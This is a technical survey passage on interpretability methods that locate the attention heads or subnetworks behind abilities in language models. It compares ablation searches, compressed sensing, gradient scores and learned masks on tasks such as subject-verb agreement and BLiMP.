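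Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021), in *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, switched the heads off. Their model translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English. It has 96 heads in the encoder and 48 that give the decoder information from the source sentence as it produces the translation. They used sequential backward selection, a form of backward elimination with no target, which repeatedly removes the head whose loss does the least harm until none are left. The order of removal ranks the heads. For the encoder this takes 4,656 evaluations per language, and each one requires translating a whole set of sentences (their development set had 1,771).

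Kim and colleagues could remove about 30% of the heads with little loss in BLEU, the translation score. This is a much smaller share than Voita and colleagues removed, but Kim and colleagues did no retraining. The compute-intensive ranking also beat several rankings that were computed from attention weights and needed less compute. Of these, the best for the encoder used a head's average highest attention weight, a measure of how sharply the head focuses.

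The most important heads were largely the same for all five languages. One decoder head, however, ranked least important for Korean but quite important for the other four. Switching it off raised the Korean score by 0.03 BLEU and lowered the others by up to 0.5.

Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, applied greedy search to subject-verb agreement. The task is to score the correct verb form, *walks* or *walk*, higher after a prompt such as "Alice" or "Alice and Bob". Africa first ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by how much the margin between the two forms changed when a head's output was replaced with its output on a prompt of the opposite number. The search then went down the ranking and kept each head that improved the accuracy of the set so far, while all other heads received outputs from randomly chosen prompts. This method combines one-shot ranking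 with forward addition, and it takes much less compute than full forward addition because it does not try every remaining head at every step.

The base condition, with a single name as the subject, needed 12 heads in 7 layers. Africa then added heads to this set for each harder condition. The last column in the table gives the share of the full model's above-chance accuracy that the subnetwork preserved, where chance is 0.50.

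| Condition | Heads | Subnetwork accuracy | Full model accuracy | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (*Alice walks*) | 12 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 75% |
| Pronoun subject | 22 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 18% |
| Plural subject | 23 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 8% |
| Negation | 29 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 7% |
| Past tense | 55 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 36% |
| Introductory word (*Surprisingly, …*) | 82 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 68% |
| Irregular verb | 97 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 74% |
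| All combined | 125 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 60% |

The sets for pronouns, plurals and negation are small because the search stopped before finding enough heads. With 23 heads, the model was barely better than guessing on plural subjects. The head counts in the second column, which run from 12 for simple agreement to 125 for the combined condition, are therefore not a reliable measure of difficulty. Africa warns against drawing conclusions from the poor scores and names missed interactions between heads, the E–F problem, as a possible cause.

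The 12-head result is also weaker than it looks. Every subject in the base condition is singular, so a subnetwork could be right by always preferring the verb form in *-s*, regardless of the subject. The 23-head set's near-failure on plurals is consistent with this. GPT-2 small itself was also right only 70% of the time. The subnetworks that preserved most of the model's accuracy in harder conditions needed more than half of its heads.

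### Compressed sensing

Greedy search mostly evaluates heads that turn out not to matter. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, instead switch off random groups of heads and calculate each head's effect from the results. Unlike the procedures above, their method is meant to find a small necessary set, which consists of the few heads whose removal does the most damage.

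Each of $M$ random masks switches off a small share of the heads, and the researchers record the model's accuracy under it. The accuracies form a list $y$. A table $\Phi$ has one row per mask and one column per head, with a 1 wherever the mask switches off that head. The unknown is the list $x$, which holds the change in accuracy that each head's removal causes. Bair and colleagues estimate it with a method called the Lasso:

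$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \; \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

The first term fits the predicted accuracies to the observed ones, with $\beta_0$ as the baseline accuracy. The second term penalizes the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The method returns the five heads with the most negative values in $\hat{x}$.

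Normally, 100 measurements cannot determine 1,024 unknowns, so the method relies on two assumptions. Sparsity means that only a few heads, $k$ out of $N$, have a notable effect. Additivity means that the effect of removing several heads is about the sum of their separate effects. If both hold, on the order of $k \log(N/k)$ measurements are enough, according to compressed sensing theory. Random masks would by chance switch off some heads more often than others, so Bair and colleagues also built balanced masks in which every head is off about equally often. These gave more stable estimates.

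They tested the method on four abilities, none of them grammatical. The table shows how many percentage points Llama 3.1 8B lost on each ability when they zeroed the five heads found by each method. The greedy search here removes the head whose loss lowers the score most, re-tests all the others, and repeats until it has removed five.

| Ability | Greedy (5,120 evaluations) | One-shot ranking (1,024) | Compressed sensing, balanced masks |
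|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 (100 evaluations) |
| Writing code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 (200) |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 (100) |

For mathematics, compressed sensing did as well as one-shot ranking with a tenth of the evaluations, and came within 7 points of greedy search with a fiftieth. Ablating five random heads lowered scores on the same problems by only about 6 points. Averaged over repeated runs, zeroing the outputs of the chosen heads lowered scores by 41 points and replacing them with their means lowered scores by 36, so the damage does not depend much on zeroing.

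However, these evaluation counts exclude tuning. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 masks, each with 1%, 2% and 5% of the heads off, and keeping the combination that finds the most damaging heads. Running all nine combinations from scratch takes 1,800 evaluations, about a third as many as greedy search needs but more than one-shot ranking needs. The full reduction in evaluations is possible only when good settings are already known.

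All four methods that Bair and colleagues compared (greedy, one-shot and two versions of compressed sensing) found the same two heads for mathematics, and removing these heads accounts for most of the damage. For code, swearing and rhyming, the methods agreed on one head each. The rest of the top five varied by method. These searches are therefore good at finding one or two dominant heads, but the other heads they list deserve less trust. Bair and colleagues also had to filter out a few "universal" heads, mostly in the first two layers, whose removal damages nearly everything, because a search that scores only one task can't distinguish them from specialised heads.

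The regression leaves interactions between heads in its error term. It can still detect E and F, because removing either one breaks the ability, so both get a large negative effect. Two heads that can replace each other are very hard to detect, because the ability suffers only when a mask removes both. For mathematics, each mask switched off 2% of the heads, so a given mask has about a 0.04% chance of removing both members of a particular pair, and 100 masks have about a 4% chance of doing so at least once. The greedy search for damaging heads has the same weakness, because removing the first of the pair causes no loss.

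Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, tried to measure the interactions instead of treating them as noise. They switched off random subsets of heads in three adjacent layers of Llama 3.1 8B and fitted many small decision trees to the resulting accuracy on history questions. They then used the trees to calculate separate effects for single heads and for combinations. Interactions within a layer accounted for a markedly larger share of the total in deep layers than in early ones. When they used the effects to decide which heads to keep, the model was more accurate than with the same number of heads chosen by the additive Lasso.

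Bair and colleagues reply that they don't need to model interactions between heads for their purpose. With 300 evaluations over all 1,024 heads, they reduced mathematics performance about as much as ProxySPEX did with 500 evaluations over 96 heads. But those 96 included the two dominant mathematics heads, and a task that depends on two strong heads is the easiest case for an additive method.

The two results are compatible. Bair and colleagues' masks leave at least 95% of the heads on, so the model stays close to its normal state and few interacting heads are off together. A search for a small sufficient set ends with most heads off, where effects measured near the intact model may no longer hold. (Shapley values are a compromise, since they average a head's effect over many different sets of active heads.) Indeed, when Bair and colleagues kept the heads they had identified and switched off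 most of the others, the model performed poorly. Compressed sensing is therefore an efficient way to find heads that an ability requires, but it does not show how few heads are enough.

### K-MSHC

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, combine random sampling with elimination and apply the search to a grammatical task. The name stands for "minimum sufficient head circuit", and $K$ is a number of heads, here written $k$. They look for the smallest set $H$ such that any $k$ of its heads can restore a certain level of performance when the rest of $H$ is off:

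$$S\big((F \setminus H) \cup H'\big) \;\ge\; S(B) + \varepsilon\,\big(S(F) - S(B)\big) \quad \text{for every } H' \subseteq H \text{ with } |H'| = k$$

$B$ is a baseline model with the candidate heads off, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of the lost performance that the $k$ heads must recover. Any set of exactly $k$ heads satisfies the formula alone, because restoring all of them gives back the full model. The definition therefore also needs another property that Chowdhary and colleagues list, which is that the model should do poorly without $H$. Because the heads outside $H$ stay on throughout, "sufficient" has a weaker meaning here than for a mask that switches off everything else.

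The search has two stages. In the first, it switches off all heads in a window of five adjacent layers, records the drop in the score, and moves the window along by one layer. Each layer gets the smallest drop of any window that contains it, so a layer ranks high only if every such window causes a large drop. (The published pseudocode starts these values at zero, which would keep them from ever rising, so they need to start at a large number.) The heads in the top quarter of the layers become the candidates, and the model with those heads switched off becomes the baseline.

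The second stage removes candidates in groups:

1. Set the group size to half the number of candidates.
2. Draw ten random groups of that size. Switch on each group in turn on top of the baseline, and note the one with the lowest score.
3. If that score is below the required level, discard the whole group, since its heads restore too little. Otherwise halve the group size, but not below $k$.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the group size is $k$ and even the worst group drawn reaches the required level.

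Chowdhary and colleagues calculate how likely the sampling is to overlook bad groups. Let $\delta$ be the share of low-impact heads among the candidates and $\delta_T$ the share above which a group of $k$ heads fails. The probability that $n$ draws all miss is at most $\exp(-2nk(\delta-\delta_T)^2)$. With ten draws and $k = 10$, the bound is 0.03% if the two shares differ by 0.2, 14% if they differ by 0.1, and 61% if they differ by 0.05. Pruning brings $\delta$ closer to $\delta_T$, so the guarantee weakens as the search nears its end, and the final set can still contain many low-impact heads.

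They ran the search 20 times per task on Gemma-9B, a Google model with about 9 billion parameters, using $k = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and batches of 50 examples. The arithmetic task was to tell correct equations, such as "1338 + 88 = 1426", from wrong ones, and the word problems put similar sums into short stories. The grammar task used sentences from BLiMP such as "Leslie isn't firing that actress" and "Leslie isn't firing that actresses".

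| Task | Score of full model | Score without the top quarter of layers | Score that ten heads must reach | Where the selected heads are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.59 | mainly layers 0–6, with some bands later |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.66 | across the whole network |
| Word problems | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.61 | layers 0–3 and 11–20 |

The thresholds in the fourth column follow from the definition with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, and they are low. A group of ten heads counts as restoring grammar if its accuracy reaches 0.59, where guessing gives 0.50. On 50 examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 0.5 is about 0.07, so a group with no grammatical information would fairly often pass by chance.

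Chowdhary and colleagues compute the score from the model's final vector at the end of each text, not from its preferences between sentences. They reduce these vectors to at most five dimensions, those along which the vectors vary most, and train a linear classifier to separate correct from incorrect examples. Having so few dimensions makes it harder for the classifier to learn the task by itself, as earlier probes could. But sentences differ mostly in topic and wording, so the reduction may discard information about a single plural ending, and a head that supplies this information would then look useless. A head can also make correct and incorrect sentences easier to separate without changing which one the model assigns a higher probability. The method therefore selects heads that make agreement detectable in the final vector, which may not be the heads the model uses to predict the noun.

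All the grammatical sentences test determiner-noun agreement, which Chowdhary and colleagues chose because it involves number. Their results for "grammar" therefore cover only this structure and can't show whether related structures share heads. Because the determiner and noun are often adjacent, the concentration in early layers may reflect short-range word combinations, and it is weak evidence about structures that span a clause. The focus on number might also make the grammar task more similar to arithmetic than a test of another structure would be.

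Chowdhary and colleagues counted how often the 20 runs selected each head and measured the overlap between tasks as the number of shared heads divided by the number of heads in either set. Grammar and arithmetic overlapped by about 20% when they included heads that the runs selected less consistently. With a stricter cut-off this fell to about 9%, compared with about 10% for arithmetic and word problems. The researchers conclude that grammar and arithmetic share many weak heads while arithmetic and word problems share more of the strong ones, but a difference of one point is too small to support that contrast. The results show more clearly that grammar and arithmetic each had a few "super-heads" that appeared in almost every run, and that these hardly overlapped between tasks. Word problems had no such heads.

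The spread of the arithmetic heads is harder to interpret. A single run can select heads only from the top quarter of the layers, so the selected heads can cover the whole network only if different runs chose different layers. Part of the apparently distributed mechanism may therefore come from differences between runs. Chowdhary and colleagues report that the selected heads varied from run to run, and they suspect that each task has several circuits that work equally well.

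## Gradient-guided search and learned masks

The searches described so far switch heads on and off and compare scores on the test set, so every candidate mask needs a separate evaluation. Because a transformer is differentiable, the backward pass used to train its weights can also give the derivative of the loss with respect to every gate at once. Researchers either use these derivatives to decide which heads to remove next, or let the gates vary continuously and train the whole mask by gradient descent.

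### The gradient importance score

Besides removing heads one at a time, Michel and colleagues ranked them by the score

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial m_h} \right|, \qquad \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial m_h} = \sum_i \left(W_O^h\, o_i^h\right) \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial x_i^{\text{mid}}}$$

where $L(x)$ is the model's loss on text $x$ and all gates are at 1. The second formula follows from the chain rule. It multiplies what the head writes at each position by the loss's sensitivity to a change in that direction. Michel and colleagues take the absolute value on each text before averaging, because a head that helps on one text and harms on another would otherwise look useless. One forward and one backward pass per text score all the heads, whereas ranking the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by ablation takes 144 runs.

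The score usually guides a loop that removes heads in batches:

```
K = F
repeat:
    for each head h in K:
        I[h] = average of |dL/dm_h| with only K on
    K_new = K without the 10% of heads with the lowest I
    if S(K_new) < 0.95 * S(F): return K
    K = K_new
```

In *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023) used this loop to find a mask for each language in a multilingual model. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) stopped at 90% instead of 95% and removed MLP blocks as well as heads. If each round removes a tenth of the original heads, the loop needs at most ten rounds, compared with 10,440 evaluations for full backward elimination on GPT-2 small.

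Choenni and colleagues also checked that the selected heads were not arbitrary. They traced the model's predictions on German texts back to the training examples that influenced them most. When the model classified product reviews, 33% of the most influential examples were German with all heads on, and 35% with the German mask. On a paraphrase task, that task's German mask also raised the share by 2 points, while random shuffles of the mask never raised it. The effect is small, but many mask studies lack this kind of control.

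Michel and colleagues could remove 20% of the heads in their translation model and 40% of those in BERT without noticeable loss, but performance dropped sharply when they removed more. Removing heads in order of $I_h$ worked better than removing them in order of their individual ablation effects, probably because most single removals changed the translation score by less than its noise, so the ablation ranking of most heads was close to arbitrary.

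Two changes make the score more precise for grammar. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces the loss with a task metric, such as the margin. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the right verb form out of two, its derivative with respect to the margin is only −0.007 when the margin is 5, so sentences that the model handles confidently hardly count. The paper also multiplies the derivative by the difference between a head's normal output and its output on an altered text. This estimates the effect of replacing the head's normal output with its output on "The sister of Cheryl", whereas the original score estimates the effect of zeroing the head.

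### Why an important head can score zero

The score is a slope at the point where every head is fully on. In the earlier four-head example, heads A and B could each supply the plural, C did harm and D did nothing. One way to extend the margin to partly open gates is

$$\text{margin} = 2\,\big[1 - (1-m_A)(1-m_B)\big] - m_C$$

The derivative with respect to $m_A$ is $2(1-m_B)$, which is zero when B is on. A and B therefore tie with the useless head D. The harmful head C gets the highest score of the four because the absolute value discards the sign.

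If the loop removes one head per round, recomputing the scores corrects the mistake, because B's derivative rises to 2 once A is off. If it removes two heads per round, it may remove A and B together, which drops the margin to −1. In GPT-2 small, a batch of 10% is 14 heads, so it can easily include both a head and its back-up.

*Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) bounds the damage from a mask by a first-order term plus a quadratic term. The importance scores supply only the first-order term, so they omit interactions between heads, which are in the quadratic term. In the example, the second derivative with respect to $m_A$ and $m_B$ is −2, so switching both heads off changes the margin by $(-1)(-1)(-2) = -2$, none of which is included in the scores.

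A head without a back-up can also score zero, because the score measures the effect of a slight change to the gate, while a mask closes it completely. For example, a head's contribution to the margin might level off once its gate $m$ is half open, as in $2\min(1, 2m)$. The slope at $m = 1$ is then zero, but switching the head off lowers the margin by 2.

### From switches to trainable gates

A trained mask measures each head's effect in many different combinations instead of only in the intact model. Each head gets a probability $\pi_h$ of being on, and training minimises the expected loss plus a price $\lambda$ for each head that is expected to be on:

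$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi}\big[L(m)\big] + \lambda \sum_h \pi_h$$

Gradient descent needs a parameter that can take any value, so $\pi_h = \sigma(\alpha_h)$, where $\sigma(\alpha) = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha})$ and $\alpha_h$ is called a logit. To draw a gate, one draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and switches the head on if

$$\alpha + \log\frac{u}{1-u} > 0$$

This is true whenever $u$ exceeds $1-\sigma(\alpha)$, so the head is on with probability $\sigma(\alpha)$, as intended. The trouble is that a tiny change in $\alpha$ almost never flips the switch, which makes the derivative zero nearly everywhere. The solution is to replace the abrupt switch with a steep but smooth function:

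$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left(\alpha + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right)\right)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls the steepness, and at low temperatures $s$ is nearly always close to 0 or 1. For a fixed draw $u$, the value $s$ now changes smoothly with $\alpha$, and its derivative is $s(1-s)/\tau$.

However, $s$ never reaches exactly 0, and a head that is almost off can still leak information. The "hard concrete" gate, which Cao and colleagues used for their masks, stretches $s$ to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips whatever falls outside 0 to 1:

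$$z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big)$$

With $\tau = 2/3$ and $\alpha = 0$, the gate is exactly 0 in 17% of draws, exactly 1 in 17% and somewhere between in the rest. With $\alpha = 3$, it is exactly 1 in 80% of draws and exactly 0 in 1%. The probability that it is not 0 has a simple formula, and its sum over all heads gives the expected size of the mask:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of heads not fully off}\big] = \sum_h \sigma(\alpha_h + \tau \log 11)$$

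Unlike a count of open gates, this sum is differentiable, so it can serve as the penalty.

The Gumbel-sigmoid gate with a straight-through gradient solves the leak differently. (The name comes from writing the random term as the difference of two draws from the Gumbel distribution, which gives the same result.) The forward pass uses a true switch, $m = 1$ if $s > 0.5$ and $m = 0$ otherwise, while the backward pass uses the derivative of $s$. Implementations write this as

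$$m = s + \big[\mathbf{1}(s > 0.5) - s\big]_{\text{no gradient}}$$

The model always runs with each head fully on or off, and the penalty is $\lambda\sum_h\sigma(\alpha_h)$. But the gradient is biased, because it is the slope of a soft gate that the forward pass does not use.

### One training step

With Gumbel-sigmoid gates, a step goes as follows:

1. Draw $u$ for each head and compute its $s$ and its gate $m$.
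2. Run the frozen model on a small batch of minimal pairs with these gates, and compute the loss, for example the negative margin.
3. Run the backward pass to get $\partial L/\partial m_h$ for every head.
4. Multiply each derivative by $s(1-s)/\tau$, add the penalty's derivative $\lambda\,\sigma(\alpha)(1-\sigma(\alpha))$, and move $\alpha$ a little in the opposite direction.

Suppose $\alpha = 0$, $\tau = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $u = 0.6$. Then $s = 0.6$ and the head is on. If opening the gate lowers the loss at a rate of 0.5, the gradient is $-0.5 \times 0.24 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = -0.095$. With a learning rate of 1, $\alpha$ rises to 0.095 and the probability that the head is on rises from 50% to 52.4%. If a head has no effect on the loss, only the penalty contributes to its gradient, and its probability falls to 49.4%. Over hundreds of steps, these small updates open some gates and close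 the others.

The average update to a head's probability depends on how much the head helps across random combinations of the other heads. Head A's average gain is $2(1-\pi_B)$, which is 1 when both probabilities are 0.5, even though its importance score was 0. As B's probability approaches 1, A's gain disappears and the penalty closes A's gate, or the same happens to B as A's probability rises. Which head remains depends on chance in the early draws, which is one reason repeated searches return different heads.

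Training can also find heads E and F, which forward addition missed because neither was useful alone. E's average gain is $2\pi_F$, which is again 1 at the start. But if a margin of 2 depends on a chain of ten heads whose gates each start at 0.5, a head's average gain is $2 \times 0.5^9$, or 0.004, and almost any penalty would close all ten gates. If the gates start at 0.95, the gain is 1.26, so it helps to start with the gates nearly open or to delay the penalty. Cao and colleagues delayed it by keeping $\lambda$ at 0 for the first quarter of training, raising it steadily over the next half and then holding it constant.

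### The penalty weight and rounding

A head stays in the mask if its average gain exceeds $\lambda$, so a higher $\lambda$ gives a smaller mask and usually a lower score. To get small masks, Cao and colleagues tried maximum $\lambda$ values of 1, 5, 25 and 125, and used the largest that kept accuracy within 10% of a fully fine-tuned model. A value of $\lambda$ means little outside the study that used it, because it depends on the units of the loss and on whether the penalty is a sum or an average over the gates.

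In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) instead fix a limit on the size of the set. During training, their $\lambda$ rises while the set is over the limit and falls while it is under.

After training, De Cao and colleagues turn the soft gates into a definite mask by setting each gate to 1 if its expected value is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. This rounding can destroy a good solution. For example, if an ability needs a total contribution of 0.8 from two interchangeable heads and training has left both gates at 0.4, rounding switches both heads off and the model loses the ability. They therefore also limit the expected number of gates that lie strictly between 0 and 1.

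Straight-through gates avoid partial values, but the search may still never have tried the final mask. If each of 144 gates independently agrees with its rounded value in 95% of draws, a whole draw matches the rounded mask only 0.06% of the time. The training score therefore can't replace a test of the rounded mask on new sentences.

### Subnetwork probing

Cao and colleagues trained hard concrete masks on BERT's weights, neurons or whole weight matrices, together with a classifier on top. Their test on random models showed that masks learn less by themselves than an ordinary probe does at recognising names. On their most syntactic task, which was to link each word to the word it depends on and label the link, the difference was smaller:

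| Method | Trained BERT | Random layers, original word vectors | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask over neurons | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Probe with one hidden layer | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |

The trained layers account for about 33 points of the mask's score and 23 of the probe's. Even with everything random, the mask and its classifier got almost 40% of the links right, so a high score alone would have been weak evidence about BERT.

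The masks remained accurate when Cao and colleagues allowed only one gate for each of 72 weight matrices, or 72 bits. Probes did much worse once they had fewer than about 20,000 bits. The location of the remaining weights is further evidence that the masks reflect something BERT had learned. The masks for parts of speech kept weights mostly in lower layers, those for dependencies kept them higher up, and those for names higher still. In the model with random layers, the remaining weights were spread evenly.

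### Agreement in an LSTM

De Cao and colleagues applied masks to subject-verb agreement in an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and has no attention heads. Theirs has 1,300 hidden units. They looked for the few units that could make the model choose the wrong verb form, and trained both the mask and the values to insert:

$$\hat{h} = (1-m) \odot h + m \odot b$$

Here $h$ is the network's state, $b$ holds the replacement values, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. A gate of 1 replaces the unit's value, and a gate of 0 leaves it unchanged. The loss is the probability of the form the model originally preferred, divided by the probability of the other form. A second term penalises changes to the model's predictions elsewhere in the sentence.

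Overwriting five units at the subject reversed the model's choice in 88.8% of cases after training on 11,000 template sentences. Overwriting the same set of units at every word reversed it in 99.3% of cases and required 3.3 units on average. The every-word search found the two number units that earlier researchers identified by ablating units one at a time, although it selected one of them in only 11 of 25 runs. It also found two new units in every run.

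The team compared their method with REINFORCE, which tries random on/off masks and raises the probability of those that do well, without computing derivatives through the gates.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Units | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, looser size limit | 100.0 | 20.0 | 5.2 |
| REINFORCE, tighter size limit | 87.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Hard concrete, tighter size limit | 92.3 | 4.3 | 0.5 |

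At the tighter limit, the hard concrete gates were better on all three measures.

For the change at the subject, the penalty on other predictions made almost no difference, which De Cao and colleagues take as a sign that the units have no other role. The evidence is limited because the sentences all follow a few simple templates. Five units are also not enough to compute agreement. The other 1,295 kept running, and the intervention may have changed the plural information at a point where a few units carry it from one large mechanism to another.

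### Causal head gating

Nam and colleagues return to attention heads and leave out the random draws. To fit gates $G_h$ between 0 and 1, they minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

where $y$ is the right answer to prompt $x$ and $\sigma^{-1}(G_h)$ is the gate's logit. A penalty on the logit pushes with the same strength wherever the gate is, so a head that has no effect on the answer drifts steadily to one end. Both fits start from gates trained with $\lambda = 0$. A positive $\lambda$ then pushes gates open and gives $G^+$, while a negative one pushes them closed and gives $G^-$. The three roles described earlier become scores:

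| Role | Score | Expected effect of removing the head |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | $G^-$ | worse performance |
| Interfering | $1 - G^+$ | better performance |
| Irrelevant | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ | none |

This taxonomy keeps the sign that the gradient importance score discards. When Nam and colleagues removed heads in order of each score, performance changed in the predicted direction. Because each head has only one parameter to fit, fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

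In a typical run, about a quarter of the heads were facilitating for syntax, similar to the share for common-sense questions (27.4%) and well below that for mathematics (52.6%). But the facilitating heads varied from run to run. In Llama 3.1 8B, 68.5% of heads were facilitating for syntax in at least one of ten runs, and only 1.4% in all ten. Since each run's gates preserve the ability, Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains several sparse sub-circuits that overlap little and are each sufficient on their own. If so, a head's role depends on which other heads are on.

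The syntax tasks come from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test questions, and the loss depends only on the log-probability of the answer. A head that helps the model read the question or produce an answer in the right format therefore also counts as facilitating. A minimal-pair margin would cancel much of the contribution from such heads, and the share of heads that facilitate syntax itself could be well below a quarter.

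Nam and colleagues address this kind of mixture with a contrastive version, which trains a mask to preserve one task while destroying another. They applied it to small word tasks, such as turning singulars into plurals, that the model can do either from a written instruction or from examples. They trained the mask on five tasks and tested it on a sixth. The mask trained to preserve learning from examples lowered accuracy on plurals from 98% to 92% when the model was given examples, and from 98% to 0% when it was given instructions. The opposite mask removed the ability to use examples but also reduced accuracy with instructions to 21%. The same objective could test whether parts of grammar can be separated, for instance by training a mask to preserve agreement while destroying reflexive binding.

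### Searching at three levels

When several sets of heads are each sufficient for a task, searches on two related tasks may return different heads even if the tasks share a mechanism. Zheng and Shi (2026) designed the search in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* with this problem in mind. They study contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to repeat words from earlier text. For example, "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" makes *Tokyo* more likely as the next word.

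They collected such prompts for 19 subtypes of relation, grouped into four families, including part–whole relations and taxonomy. They used Gumbel-sigmoid gates on the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B to search for heads whose removal restores the preference for the right answer. They ran this search on each subtype, on a mixture within each family and on a mixture of all subtypes, and kept the 80 heads with the highest gate scores from each search.

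In the next table, recovery is the share of the lost margin that removing the heads restores. The last column shows how often the right answer was among the model's top three guesses on other relation questions without a distracting sentence. With all heads on, that rate was 82.9%.

| Heads removed | Recovery | Other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 from the mixture of all subtypes | 1.46 | 84.1 |
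| 80 from the tested subtype's family | 1.31 | 82.2 |
| 80 from the tested subtype | 1.40 | 78.5 |
| 80 from the family, excluding the first set | 0.96 | – |
| 80 random heads | −0.09 | – |

The global search therefore worked as well as the specific ones and did less damage elsewhere. The set of heads it found shared 32.8 heads on average with a subtype's set, compared with 6.25 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi conclude that each search finds both a shared core of heads and heads specific to the family or subtype.

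Some of their other evidence is weaker. They stress that 75 of the 80 global heads appear in at least one subtype's set, but 19 random sets of 80 heads would together contain about 63 of them. Recovery also drops when they exclude the global heads from a family's set, but removing the highest-ranked heads would lower it in any case.

The learned mask contributes only a ranking of the heads to the result. Zheng and Shi average the penalty over all heads, so their $\lambda$ of 0.025 comes to about 0.00002 per head, far too little to keep the set small. They chose the number 80 by separately comparing four sizes. Training the mask takes far less computation than a greedy search would. Training on one subtype takes 450 steps with two prompts each, or 900 prompts. A greedy search that removed 80 of 1,024 heads would need 78,760 evaluations, and with 120 prompts per evaluation it would process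 over nine million prompts.

None of their relations is grammatical, but the design would apply directly to grammar, with BLiMP's 67 paradigms as the subtypes and its broader phenomena as the families.

### DiscoGP

Most of these objectives reward a mask for what it keeps and ignore what it leaves behind. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, add a term for the rest of the model. Their method, DiscoGP, trains Gumbel-sigmoid gates on individual weights and on connections, where a connection carries one component's output to a later component's input. It minimises

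$$-\sum_x \log p_m(\hat{y} \mid x) \;-\; \lambda_c \sum_x \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K} \log p_{1-m}(y_k \mid x) \;+\; \lambda_s \cdot (\text{expected share of gates on})$$

The first term rewards the kept part for giving the full model's answer $\hat{y}$. The second is computed with the mask reversed and is lowest when this leftover network gives all $K$ possible answers the same probability.

In the four-head example, the mask that keeps only A leaves B in the remaining network, which still predicts *bake* correctly. The second term therefore favours adding B to the mask. That leaves C and D, which together make *bakes* more likely than *bake*, so the term also favours adding C. The final set is A, B and C, which includes the back-up that an ordinary sufficient set omits.

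The ideal accuracy for a leftover network on minimal pairs is 50%. A much lower score is no better than a high one, because a network that is usually wrong still carries information about the right answer. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), the earlier version of the work, reports a leftover accuracy of 21% for one of its masks on agreement. In the 2025 version, DiscoGP's leftover networks scored between 39% and 52% on grammar.

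### Greedy and learned masks on the same grammatical tasks

The 2025 paper also compares search methods on six BLiMP paradigms in GPT-2 small. Two test whether *himself*, *herself* or *themselves* matches its antecedent in gender or number, and four test determiner-noun agreement ("Raymond is selling this sketch/sketches"). ACDC, the greedy algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, works backwards from the output and keeps each connection whose removal has more than a set effect. EAP makes similar decisions using gradient estimates, though Yu and colleagues class it as greedy. Edge Pruning trains gates on connections only. The table gives accuracy, with the percentage of connections kept in brackets.

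| Paradigm | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning | DiscoGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive gender | 83.3 (6.5) | 89.3 (4.9) | 88.4 (6.6) | 98.5 (3.9) |
| Reflexive number | 81.0 (6.3) | 95.3 (8.7) | 87.9 (2.8) | 99.7 (1.9) |
| Determiner-noun | 85.3 (7.4) | 85.7 (9.8) | 83.7 (2.3) | 95.3 (1.9) |
| … with irregular noun | 62.7 (6.6) | 60.0 (8.9) | 67.1 (2.5) | 95.8 (1.7) |
| … with adjective between | 82.4 (7.0) | 83.5 (9.9) | 50.3 (7.1) | 95.5 (5.7) |
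| … with both | 50.2 (9.5) | 60.7 (6.9) | 56.3 (12.9) | 95.1 (6.2) |
| Average | 74.2 (7.2) | 79.1 (8.2) | 72.3 (5.7) | 96.7 (3.6) |

DiscoGP is the most accurate on every paradigm and keeps the fewest connections. Edge Pruning also learns a mask, but on average it is slightly less accurate than the greedy ACDC, with somewhat fewer connections. Training the mask is therefore not enough to explain DiscoGP's lead. Most of the lead seems to come from the gates on weights, since a mask over weights alone averages 95.6% accuracy.

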